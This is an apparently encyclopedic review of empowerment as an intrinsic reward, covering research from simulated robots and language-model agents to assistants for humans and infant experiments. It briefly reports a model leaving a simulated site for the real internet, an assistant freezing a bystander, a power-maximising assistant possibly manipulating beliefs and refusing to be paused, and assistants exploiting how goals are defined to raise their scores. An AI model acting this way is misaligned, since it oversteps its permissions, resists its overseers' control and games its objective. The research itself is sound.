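Both intrinsic rewards helped greatly in the first task, where curiosity worked better than the empowerment-inspired reward. The differences in the second task were not statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent was faster than the other two, but its advantage over the agent without an intrinsic reward was small (p = 0.041, in one of nine comparisons).

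The reward measured the influence of the agent's current behaviour over one step, so it was closer to effective empowerment than to potential empowerment. Linking it to either requires several assumptions. Massari and colleagues also tuned the networks by hand for each task, and they called their results preliminary. The results show that a reward for influence can help an agent explore, but not that it helps more than curiosity does.

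### Several agents at once

When several agents seek empowerment in the same world, each can limit what the others control. Shah and colleagues studied this in 2026 with the linear approximation, treating other agents' actions as noise. Each agent calculates the best way to distribute its power over its possible actions, given what the others are doing. The agents repeat this calculation until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none could gain by changing only its own distribution. Each then acts to increase its own empowerment.

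The researchers first joined the tips of two motor-driven pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled one motor and sensed only its own angle. If one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to reach the upright position and hold the other pendulum down through the tendon. The stronger agent thus took control away from the weaker one without any reward for doing so. If the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could end up upright, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent.

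The researchers then made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. With this help, the other agent got upright in many cases where its motor alone would have been too weak.

They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents did only this, the whole flock soon moved in one direction and average empowerment fell, because the neighbours' influence left each agent little control over its own heading. When each agent could also steer and maximised its empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another flock of 100 agents, all but one leader acted to maximise the leader's empowerment. These agents lined up with each other, while the leader moved against them.

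These patterns depend on the sensor. Shah and colleagues contrast them with the single aligned flock that formed in a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, where agents maximised the number of different views they could reach.

### Skills Estimate Empowerment

Calculating empowerment directly is impractical in larger worlds with complicated bodies or long tasks. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, a preprint from October 2026, addresses this with an algorithm called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). SEE trains one policy to seek empowered states and a set of skills to estimate how empowered those states are. Each training episode has two phases.

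1. The seeking policy acts for 100 steps, and the agent records the state it has reached.
2. The agent picks a skill at random and follows it for the rest of the episode. As in other skill discovery methods, skills earn more reward if a network can easily recognise them from their results.

The agent estimates empowerment in a state by averaging its predicted values for eight randomly chosen skills. The seeking policy receives this estimate as its reward.

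Switching between phases makes the agent practise its skills in the places that the seeking policy reaches. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained the seeking policy and the skills in separate episodes that all began at the usual starting point. The skills still worked from there, but the seeking policy no longer reliably reached the middle of the arena or the blocks in the tasks below, probably because the agent had no good estimates of empowerment away from the starting point.

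The researchers chose which changes counted as outcomes in each of their four tasks.

| Task | Outcomes that count | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot with a ball in an arena | All 42 sensor values | Walks to the middle | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer, the same robot and arena | The ball's position | Walks to the ball | Kick it in different directions |
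| BuilderBench, a gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions | Moves behind the blocks and stays | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The 12 kinds of item the player can carry | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

The first two tasks differ mainly in what counts as an outcome, and this difference alone makes the robot look for the ball instead of open space.

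In the three robot tasks, the researchers compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with Latent-GCE, both of which estimate open-loop empowerment. They trained SEE and Latent-GCE five times each, and Mohamed and Rezende's method three times. Neither older method moved the robot to the middle of the arena. Latent-GCE sometimes led the robot to the ball, but the robot then kicked the ball into a corner, where it had less control over the ball. In the gripper task, the gripper disturbed the blocks under both older methods but did not stay near them.

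This is good evidence that SEE works on harder tasks than the tested versions of the older methods could solve. However, much of the code for those versions had to be written for the comparison and adapted to new kinds of data. In a check on two simple systems, the tested version of Latent-GCE found the most empowered states, but that of Mohamed and Rezende's method did not. The latter's poor results on the robots are therefore weaker evidence of what the original method could achieve.

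### Tools, houses and survival in Craftax-Classic

Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie. The agent received no reward for them, but the researchers counted them to check whether it was learning anything useful. They report that SEE consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode after a billion steps. The best earlier intrinsic method unlocked about 5.5, a figure they took from Faisal Mohamed and colleagues (2026).

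The two methods may have had different amounts of experience. The settings listed for SEE specify two billion steps per run, plus 0.9 extra simulated steps for each of these, which the agent used to practise skills from copied states. The official count excludes the extra steps, so a full run uses about 3.8 billion simulated steps in total.

A more important difference is that the researchers defined empowerment over the player's inventory alone. They excluded health, hunger and thirst because the agent could otherwise have gained empowerment from a skill that lowers its own health. The precaution is sensible, but it builds in their view of what matters in the game. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for obtaining each of the 12 items for the first time, and another four are for placing a stone, plant, table or furnace, which uses up items. An agent that learns to vary its inventory will therefore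 collect many achievements almost automatically. The result shows that SEE can learn to control a complicated inventory, but not that an agent would discover for itself that the inventory is worth controlling.

The achievement count also covers both phases of the episode. In one illustrated episode, the agent followed the seeking policy to collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden sword. It then followed different skills to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, mine stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy. The total therefore reflects both how well the agent finds empowered states and how well its skills explore.

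Two of the paper's comparisons, each with three training runs per variant, show that achievements and estimated empowerment can diverge. The first concerns a term that compares the true skill with random alternatives. CSF omits this term to encourage exploration, while SEE leaves it out for the first 30% of training and then introduces it gradually, so that its estimates bound empowerment by the end. The agent scored highest, with more than 9 achievements, when the term was left out throughout, even though the estimates then no longer bounded empowerment. It reached far fewer achievements when the term was included from the beginning.

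In the second comparison, the empowerment estimates collapsed because the network also trained on moments from the middle of skills, but the agent still reached many achievements. A high score in Craftax-Classic is therefore not good evidence that an agent has found highly empowered states.

The most striking behaviour is building. Early in one of the five training runs, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which the researchers describe as a house that protects it from enemies at night. For the other four runs, the paper shows selected pictures of objects the agent had placed, but does not state how often the agents built such structures or whether they kept enemies out.

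A simpler explanation is that placing a table or a plant changes the inventory, so skills that place objects are easy to recognise even if the objects provide no shelter. Also, if the houses appeared in the first 30% of training, the agent built them before its reward included the term that makes it a bound on empowerment. Comparing how often agents build walls with and without enemies nearby could separate these explanations.

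The agents also learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons, which fits the theory because a dead agent can no longer change its inventory. The researchers compared them with an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. According to the paper, that agent learned to survive but did not learn more complex crafting. This suggests that an empowerment-seeking agent does more than try to stay alive. However, the researchers published no numbers for the comparison, and crafting contributes directly to the empowerment reward but only indirectly to the survival reward.

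### Settling on one controllable object

An agent can have high empowerment in a place where there is little worth doing. Suppose a room contains a dial with 1,024 settings, and the agent can choose any of them in one step. If it senses the dial, its one-step empowerment is 10 bits. A workshop next door where it could produce 200 different results in one step would give it only 7.64 bits. An agent seeking to maximize empowerment would stay at the dial, even if it never turned it.

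The dial is a version of Belikov's switch that has many settings. Belikov notes that an agent can also settle in any small area with many reachable states.

Simulated agents often settle in this way. The pendulum stays upright, and the gripper stays behind the blocks. Salge and colleagues' climbing agent built for about 700 turns and then mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. Whether the same would happen in Craftax-Classic is unknown, because the seeking policy acts for only 100 steps before a skill takes over. An agent that sought empowerment for the whole game might keep developing new tools or stop beside its crafting table.

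One remedy is to leave the dial out of the sensor when calculating empowerment, as SEE does with health and hunger. This works only if a designer knows in advance which objects will trap the agent.

Belikov suggests combining drives with different weaknesses, and Salge and colleagues also saw empowerment as one of several complementary motivations. Curiosity could make the agent leave the dial to explore the workshop, but only if the bonus for learning there exceeded the difference of 2.36 bits per step. Once the agent had learned how everything in the workshop worked, the bonus would disappear and the agent would return to the dial, so the combination helps only as long as the world has enough left to learn.

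Belikov also proposed limiting the agent's energy, which would force it to leave the dial to find food. This has not been tested, and the agent might leave the dial only to eat. In a four-room simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an empowerment agent that needed food merely alternated between eating and returning to the middle of a room.

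## Empowerment of language-model agents and of the people they assist

The agents in these simulations were designed to seek empowerment. Researchers have also measured the empowerment of agents built for other purposes, particularly language-model agents, which read text such as a web page and respond with an action such as a click. Others have trained assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they help.

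### Estimating influence from text

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate effective empowerment, the influence that an agent's behaviour actually exerts. For each state the agent visits, they take the mutual information between its next action and the state a random number of steps later, then average this over all visited states.

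Counting how often each action leads to each state does not work well with text, because two differently worded descriptions of the same state are counted as two states. The EELMA algorithm uses a pretrained language model to turn each observation and action into a vector, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar vectors. It then trains two contrastive scores. One measures how well the current observation and action together predict a later observation, and the other measures how well the current observation alone predicts it. The empowerment estimate is the average difference between the two scores. If a click on "buy" makes a payment page four times as likely to appear later, that combination of click and page contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the average.

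Training each score maximises a lower bound, but the difference between the two scores is neither an upper nor a lower bound. EELMA's estimates can be negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of a grid with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the influence directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. When they varied the wording of the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

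They also compared agents that reasoned in writing before each action with agents that did not. Reasoning raised effective empowerment from 0.01 to 0.19 bits in the grid and from 0.09 to 0.29 bits in the puzzle. Because the games were the same, the agents' potential empowerment was unchanged, and reasoning only increased how much of it they used.

### Correlation with task success

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a measure of general capability that needs no list of goals. They tested it with four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on simulated websites. On three of the sites (GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages), empowerment had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward discounted for the number of steps taken. On the fourth, an online shop, there was no clear relationship. They suggest that the agents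 could navigate the shop but could not reason well enough about prices. Across all four sites the correlation was 0.39, compared with −0.04 to 0.16 for simple measures of varied behaviour.

Two of the exceptions show how an agent can have influence without being competent. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the simulated site for the real internet. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, three sizes of Qwen2.5 ranked in the same order by empowerment as by reward on airline tasks, but in the opposite order on retail tasks. All three models failed at least 93% of the retail tasks. The smaller ones invented many different invalid commands, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as control.

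The correlation does not show that more influence would make an agent more successful. An agent stuck in a loop has little influence and also fails its task, so one fault can lower both scores. It also does not show that language models seek empowerment, because Song and colleagues calculated empowerment afterwards from agents that were pursuing assigned tasks.

The estimate also depends on how varied those tasks are. If four equally common goals each require a different first click, a perfect agent can have 2 bits of effective empowerment at the first step. An equally capable agent that always has the same goal and takes the same best action in each state has zero bits.

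Empowerment can also be estimated for individual actions, which may be useful for monitoring. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to the shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a valid username is useless without the password. EELMA thus gave a higher estimate to an action that opened up much more of the site to the agent, although the benchmark did not reward logging in.

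### Raising a person's empowerment

An assistant usually tries to work out what a person wants and then helps them get it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing the person's empowerment instead. Their assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c · E_human,

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's estimated empowerment, and c sets its weight.

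The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets. Four of the methods infer the goal from the person's movements or estimate empowerment, and the last uses a quicker substitute for empowerment.

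| Assistant's method | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

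Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would move the block because it restricts the person. This makes it more reliable when the goal is unclear, but slower than one that has correctly identified the goal.

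The variance of end states is quick enough to calculate while a person is using the system. Unlike empowerment, it depends on how far apart outcomes are. But it cannot separate the person's influence from noise unless the noise is small and similar everywhere. Du and colleagues used it in a study where people flew a simulated lunar lander and an assistant adjusted their commands. The assistant learned to stabilise the lander, and people landed successfully more often.

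In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced potential empowerment with effective empowerment, which they estimated with contrastive learning. Their assistant increases the influence of the actions a person actually takes, so it favours states the person is trying to reach over other reachable states. They found that it could help simulated people in a harder version of the block grid and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Song and colleagues proposed effective empowerment as a measure of capability because of a guarantee from this work, which is similar to the one Ji and colleagues proved.

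*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. A programmer has little influence when writing code that is easy to predict, so the paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

To find these places, a language model calculates the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word) in existing programs. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η). With the threshold η set to 0.32, this limit is about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the assistant learns to stop after three. This training requires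 no feedback from users.

The method relies on the fact that the information a token gives about later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about the token itself. Predictable tokens therefore have low effective empowerment. An unpredictable token can still lack useful influence. For example, a variable's name is hard to guess and appears throughout the program, so choosing it affects a lot of text without changing what the program does.

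Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by the language model Gemma-3-27B. They then tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with Gemma acting as the programmer. Gemma solved more than twice as many problems with a Llama-3.1-8B assistant trained with Empower as with the best alternative.

In a double-blind study, 18 people used two assistants for 15 minutes each. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

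| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. The lower deletion count is hard to interpret because Empower's suggestions were about half as long. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops when it is unsure, but it didn't measure whether they had more control over their programs. The assistant was also much less cautious than the one in the simulations because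 its threshold of η = 4 lets the total probability fall to about 0.06.

### Harm to bystanders

Each of these assistants served one person, but assistants often work around other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the block grid. By their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and measured influence over three steps. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

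| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts even a tiny decrease, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was random could disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts. Most of these percentages are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm. The 96% for the goal-inference assistant is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

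In one layout, an empowerment-maximising assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. The assistants were not rewarded for harming the bystander, but they had no reason to avoid it.

Yang and colleagues tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

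### Influence over things nobody wants

Even with only one person present, increasing their empowerment may not help them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, shows this with a small example. A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. They want to enter one particular room, and they have three steps. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

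If the switches work, the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each step. This gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors are unlocked, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps and then stay there, or stay in the hall throughout. This gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore enables the switches and leaves every door locked.

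Counting only the final state after three steps doesn't change the choice. The person can reach 64 settings of the board, which is 6 bits, but only five locations, which is 2.32 bits. Leaving the switches out of the calculation would help, but has the same drawback as leaving out the dial.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that results, which measures how well an observer could infer the goal. They prove that

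B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the path. B is a minimum calculated from the person's chances of reaching each possible goal. If all four rooms are equally likely goals and the doors work, goal revelation is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the switches work, the person keeps trying a locked door and the path is the same whatever they want, so goal revelation is zero.

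They apply this objection to earlier work on assistance, including Myers and colleagues' work. In this example, however, effective empowerment leads to the right choice, because a person who only tries doors has 2 bits of realised influence when the doors work and none when the switches work. It would lead to the wrong choice if the person gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random, because they would then have 9 bits of realised influence.

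Realised influence and goal revelation can both stay high even when a person never gets what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and a control panel delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise shows an error. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires and the person doesn't learn to press the other button, they get the wrong result 90% of the time and an error otherwise. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well. B falls from 0.53 bits to zero, because it depends on whether the person gets what they want.

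These examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. In 57.8% of them, the same state out of 50 ranked highest on both empowerment and goal revelation, and the state with the most goal revelation was usually among the most empowered. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations and drafted the text, but the two examples are small enough to check by hand.

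### Measuring whether people can attain their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead of influence. They treat a goal as a set of states the person might want to be in. For each possible goal g, the assistant estimates C_g, the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. The person's individual power is

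I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, summed over all possible goals,

where ζ is greater than 1 and makes reliable options count for more. They suggest ζ = 2. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power.

The assistant doesn't have to guess the person's goal, but it needs a model of how they would behave under each possible goal. The measure can therefore account for people's mistakes, and swapping the wires in the control panel would lower it. In the example with the rooms, suppose the five possible goals are being in each of the four rooms and being in the hall. Ignoring discounting, the person has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of power if the doors work and zero if only the switches do, so the assistant turns on the doors.

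Because individual power gives extra weight to reliability, its ranking of states can still differ from that of option value. In the earlier comparison, waiting in state Y, with three targets and an 80% chance of hitting the chosen one, was slightly better than waiting in state X, with two targets that are certain to be hit if chosen. With ζ = 2 and each target as a goal, individual power is log₂(3 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.94 bits at Y and 1 bit at X, so it ranks X higher.

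To deal with bystanders, Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

where ξ is positive and controls how strongly the formula favours those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while one with 4 bits and one with none give P ≈ −0.09. A simple sum would treat these cases as equal. The paper derives these formulas from explicit axioms but leaves testing them to later work.

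An assistant that maximises such a measure could still behave in unwelcome ways. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) says the possible effects include manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused, and it calls for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

The results also depend on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state satisfy at least one goal, and suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. If the list for the hall also included every setting of the switchboard, the person would have about 6.0 bits of power with working switches and 2.6 with working doors, so the assistant would lock the doors again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could also exploit the choice of goals to raise its score.

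## Experiments with infants and children

According to the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximising their empowerment. Infants are good subjects for testing this hypothesis because nobody has assigned them a task and they control very little. Psychologists began giving infants small amounts of control in the late 1960s, long before anyone had defined empowerment, so they were studying other questions.

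### Mobiles, pillows and lights

The American psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier devised the best-known of these experiments while trying to calm her six-week-old son. As *Making the World Behave* (2021) recounts, she tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile above his crib, so that the mobile moved when he kicked. He kicked more with the belt attached than without it.

In the standard version, a ribbon connects the infant's leg to one of two stands on the crib. The ribbon runs to an empty stand for three minutes, to the stand holding the mobile for nine, and to the empty stand again for three. The infant feels the ribbon throughout but controls the mobile only in the middle period, when kicking more vigorously moves it more. In the first published study, from 1969, infants aged two or three months (the review gives both ages) doubled or tripled their kicking rate within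 a few minutes.

In 1978, Rovee-Collier and colleagues tested whether infants kick more merely because they are excited. Jean Piaget had similarly interpreted his two-month-old son's arm movements under hanging toys as expressions of joy. Only the limb attached to the mobile by a ribbon became more active. When the researchers moved the ribbon to the other leg, infants kicked more with that leg and less with the first.

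John Watson used a pressure-sensitive pillow that let infants move a mobile by turning their heads. Papoušek and Papoušek let infants switch on a pattern of lights in a similar way. Alison Gopnik reports in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* that infants in such experiments kept acting after they had stopped watching the result, except for a brief glance to check that it had happened. In Watson's 1972 study, infants smiled and cooed when their actions consistently moved the mobile, but not when it moved independently of what they did.

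Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, cite considerable evidence that infants notice connections between their actions and the results by the age of two or three months, and some evidence that they do so from birth. A case study suggests that control might also matter to infants who develop slowly. Watson, Hayes and Vietze, in *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy*, gave a pillow-operated mobile to an eight-month-old girl who had developed only as far as a typical six-week-old. She learned to move it by kicking, and began to smile at the mobile and at her mother for the first time. Because the study had only one child and no comparison, it cannot show whether she smiled because of the control or the extra stimulation.

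### Alternating movement and stillness

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, repeated the ribbon experiment with 16 infants aged three to four months, using motion-capture cameras to record the infants' feet and the mobile 100 times a second. The mobile stayed still for two minutes, and then an experimenter made it turn for two minutes regardless of what the infant did. Next, the infant controlled it through the ribbon for up to six minutes. Finally, the researchers detached the ribbon and left the mobile still for two more minutes.

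Infants moved their feet an average of 6.1 metres per minute while the experimenter turned the mobile, 34% less than at the start. They moved them 6.4 metres in the first minute with the ribbon attached and 10.1 metres in their most active minute. After losing control of the mobile, they continued at 10.3 metres per minute, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to get it moving again.

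The increase is less impressive than it looks, because picking each infant's most active minute guarantees a figure at least as high as the first minute's. The figures also imply that infants moved about 9.2 metres per minute before the mobile had moved, so most of the increase was a recovery from the earlier drop. The experiment had no comparison group of infants who never had control, so restlessness could also explain some of the increase.

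The averages hide large differences between infants. One boy's movement nearly doubled after about a minute and a half with the ribbon, while one girl's was still slowly increasing after six minutes. Sloan and colleagues think a sudden burst of movement marks the moment an infant discovers that they control the mobile.

They also found that infants alternated between moving for about 3.2 seconds and pausing for about 2.3 seconds. In Florida Atlantic University's *That A-Ha Moment*, Sloan argues that babies who were only responding to the mobile's motion should have kicked more, not paused. Pauses are informative because an infant who never stopped kicking could not rule out that something else was moving the mobile. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, interpret the alternation as a strategy that gives up immediate reward to increase empowerment.

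A simplified calculation supports part of this interpretation. Suppose the mobile turns exactly when the infant moves. An infant who never stops moving keeps the mobile turning constantly, so the infant's effective empowerment (the influence actually exerted) is zero. An infant who moves for 3.2 seconds out of every 5.5 has an effective empowerment of about 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. Potential empowerment, the influence the infant could exert, is 1 bit in both cases, so it gives the infant a reason to want the ribbon attached but not to alternate between moving and stopping.

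But infants could produce this pattern without seeking any kind of empowerment. Sloan and colleagues note that the infants also froze when the experimenter turned the mobile. An infant who tends to move spontaneously and to freeze at the sight of a moving mobile will set it moving, freeze until it stops, and then move again. The boy in the example did this at first, but after his burst of activity he moved almost continuously, varying the speed of his kicks. Moving this way would reduce his effective empowerment if the mobile could only be on or off. But the mobile turned faster when he kicked harder, so he could have conveyed more than 1 bit without pausing.

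### Reinforcement, contingency or empowerment

Ordinary reinforcement explains much of this behaviour. If a moving mobile is rewarding, infants should kick more with the leg that moves it and switch legs when the ribbon is moved to the other one. They should also keep kicking for a while after the mobile stops responding, as animals usually do when a reward disappears. Infants moved less when the experimenter turned the mobile, which Sloan and colleagues treat as evidence against this explanation. But kicking had no effect at that stage, and reinforcement strengthens only actions that lead to the reward.

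It is harder to explain why infants kept acting when they hardly looked at the mobile, and why they smiled only when they controlled it. In a passage that Gopnik quotes, Rovee-Collier concluded in 1979 that control itself "seems to have become the reward". On this view, reinforcement and a desire for control are compatible, because infants learn through reinforcement and control is the reward.

Infants might seek control because they enjoy noticing that an event depends on what they do (contingency detection), rather than because they want empowerment. The simplest measure of contingency is the difference between how often the effect follows the action and how often it occurs without the action. In experiments Watson published in 1979, changing either frequency affected how quickly infants learned. Empowerment also depends on both frequencies, so this result does not distinguish the two explanations.

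An experiment could distinguish the effect of empowerment from that of the difference in how often a mobile moves with and without a kick by comparing two unreliable mobiles. Suppose one moves after half of all kicks and never otherwise, while the other moves after three-quarters of kicks and a quarter of the time when the infant doesn't kick. The difference in frequency is 0.5 for both, but the infant's empowerment is 0.32 bits with the first and 0.19 bits with the second. An experiment could also vary the number of effects. With eight kinds of kick that each play a different note, an infant would have 3 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a single note that they can play or not play. The classic experiments compared having control with not having it, so they do not show whether infants prefer more control to less.

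In *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, Fujihira and Taga (2023) write that it remains unclear how infants' spontaneous movements become organised into deliberate action.

### Gopnik's thesis about causal learning

Gopnik uses the infant studies to argue more generally that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world necessarily increases its empowerment. She also argues the converse, that increasing its empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, even if the model is only implicit.

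Gopnik's argument starts from the interventionist account of causation, developed by the philosopher James Woodward and others, which holds that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. A barometer does not cause the weather, because changing its reading would not change the weather. Empowerment likewise depends on what changes when an agent acts. Gopnik concludes that an agent looking for ways to control things will find causes, and vice versa.

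This could help explain how children learn causes. A standard theory holds that they compare possible causal diagrams with the evidence, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams without loops. A child who looks for things that change in response to actions has far fewer possibilities to consider. Gopnik acknowledges that mutual information is hard to calculate, and suggests that children might begin with simple correlations between actions and outcomes.

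Whether the thesis is true depends on the kind of empowerment. An agent that presses the dimmer's four buttons at random already has 2 bits of both potential and effective empowerment. Learning which button does what raises its estimate of its empowerment, but not the empowerment itself. The agent gains option value, because it can now get the light level it wants every time instead of one time in four.

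Some causal knowledge doesn't provide even this benefit. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides still cannot control either. Gopnik replies that the intervention need only be conceivable. This is a reasonable answer for a theory of causation, but empowerment counts only actions that the agent can take. Knowing when the tide will rise helps a sailor decide when to leave harbour, but the sailor can get the times from a printed tide table without knowing that the moon causes the tides.

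The claim also fails in the other direction, because an agent can gain empowerment without learning anything, for example by walking out of a corner. An agent can also control something while misunderstanding its causes, because its actions may not be ideal interventions. Yiu and colleagues explain that an ideal intervention changes one variable directly, is not caused by the variables under study, and has no separate effect on anything further down the causal chain.

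If a button raises a lever and, through a separate wire, lights a lamp, a child who can press it has 1 bit of influence over the lever and 1 bit over the lamp. The child always sees the lever go up when the lamp lights, and may conclude that the lever turns on the lamp. They would have to move the lever by hand to find the mistake, but doing so would not increase their empowerment over the lamp, so they would need to be curious about how the device works.

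Yiu and colleagues accept that existing theories do not fully capture the link they propose. In the standard mathematics of causal models, interventions come from outside the model, whereas a real experimenter uses a model to decide what to try. In reinforcement learning, an agent may have no model. They call for a formal theory that connects causal models with reinforcement learning. The remaining part of Gopnik's thesis is the plausible claim that acting on things and watching what changes is a good way to discover many causes.

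### Empowerment over one's own models

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, bring learning into the definition by treating changes to an agent's model as its actions. They define representational empowerment as

R(z) = max I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z), taken over all distributions of U,

where z is the agent's present model together with a library of concepts it can reuse, U is a sequence of T edits, and Z_T is the result. An edit might add a cause, remove one or describe something in more detail.

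By this formula, a child who can give a toy any of eight names has 3 bits of representational empowerment, even though the name makes no difference to what the child can do. Dai and colleagues therefore also define a version that distinguishes models only by which goals the agent can achieve with them. In this version, the names add nothing, and neither would learning about the moon if it helped with no goal. But losing an ability still counts as a distinct outcome, so a child who could either keep or forget the rule for opening a door would have 1 bit from that choice alone.

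The experiment tested the idea with 70 adults, aged 18 to 40, but no children. Participants investigated how the temperature, colour and weight of flasks affected one another. At each step they chose whether to see the results in two, four or eight levels of detail, and then changed one property. Four levels were enough for the goals they had to achieve later. Participants chose four levels 43% of the time overall, rising from 35% in the first task to 46% in the last. In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted the choice of detail better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did.

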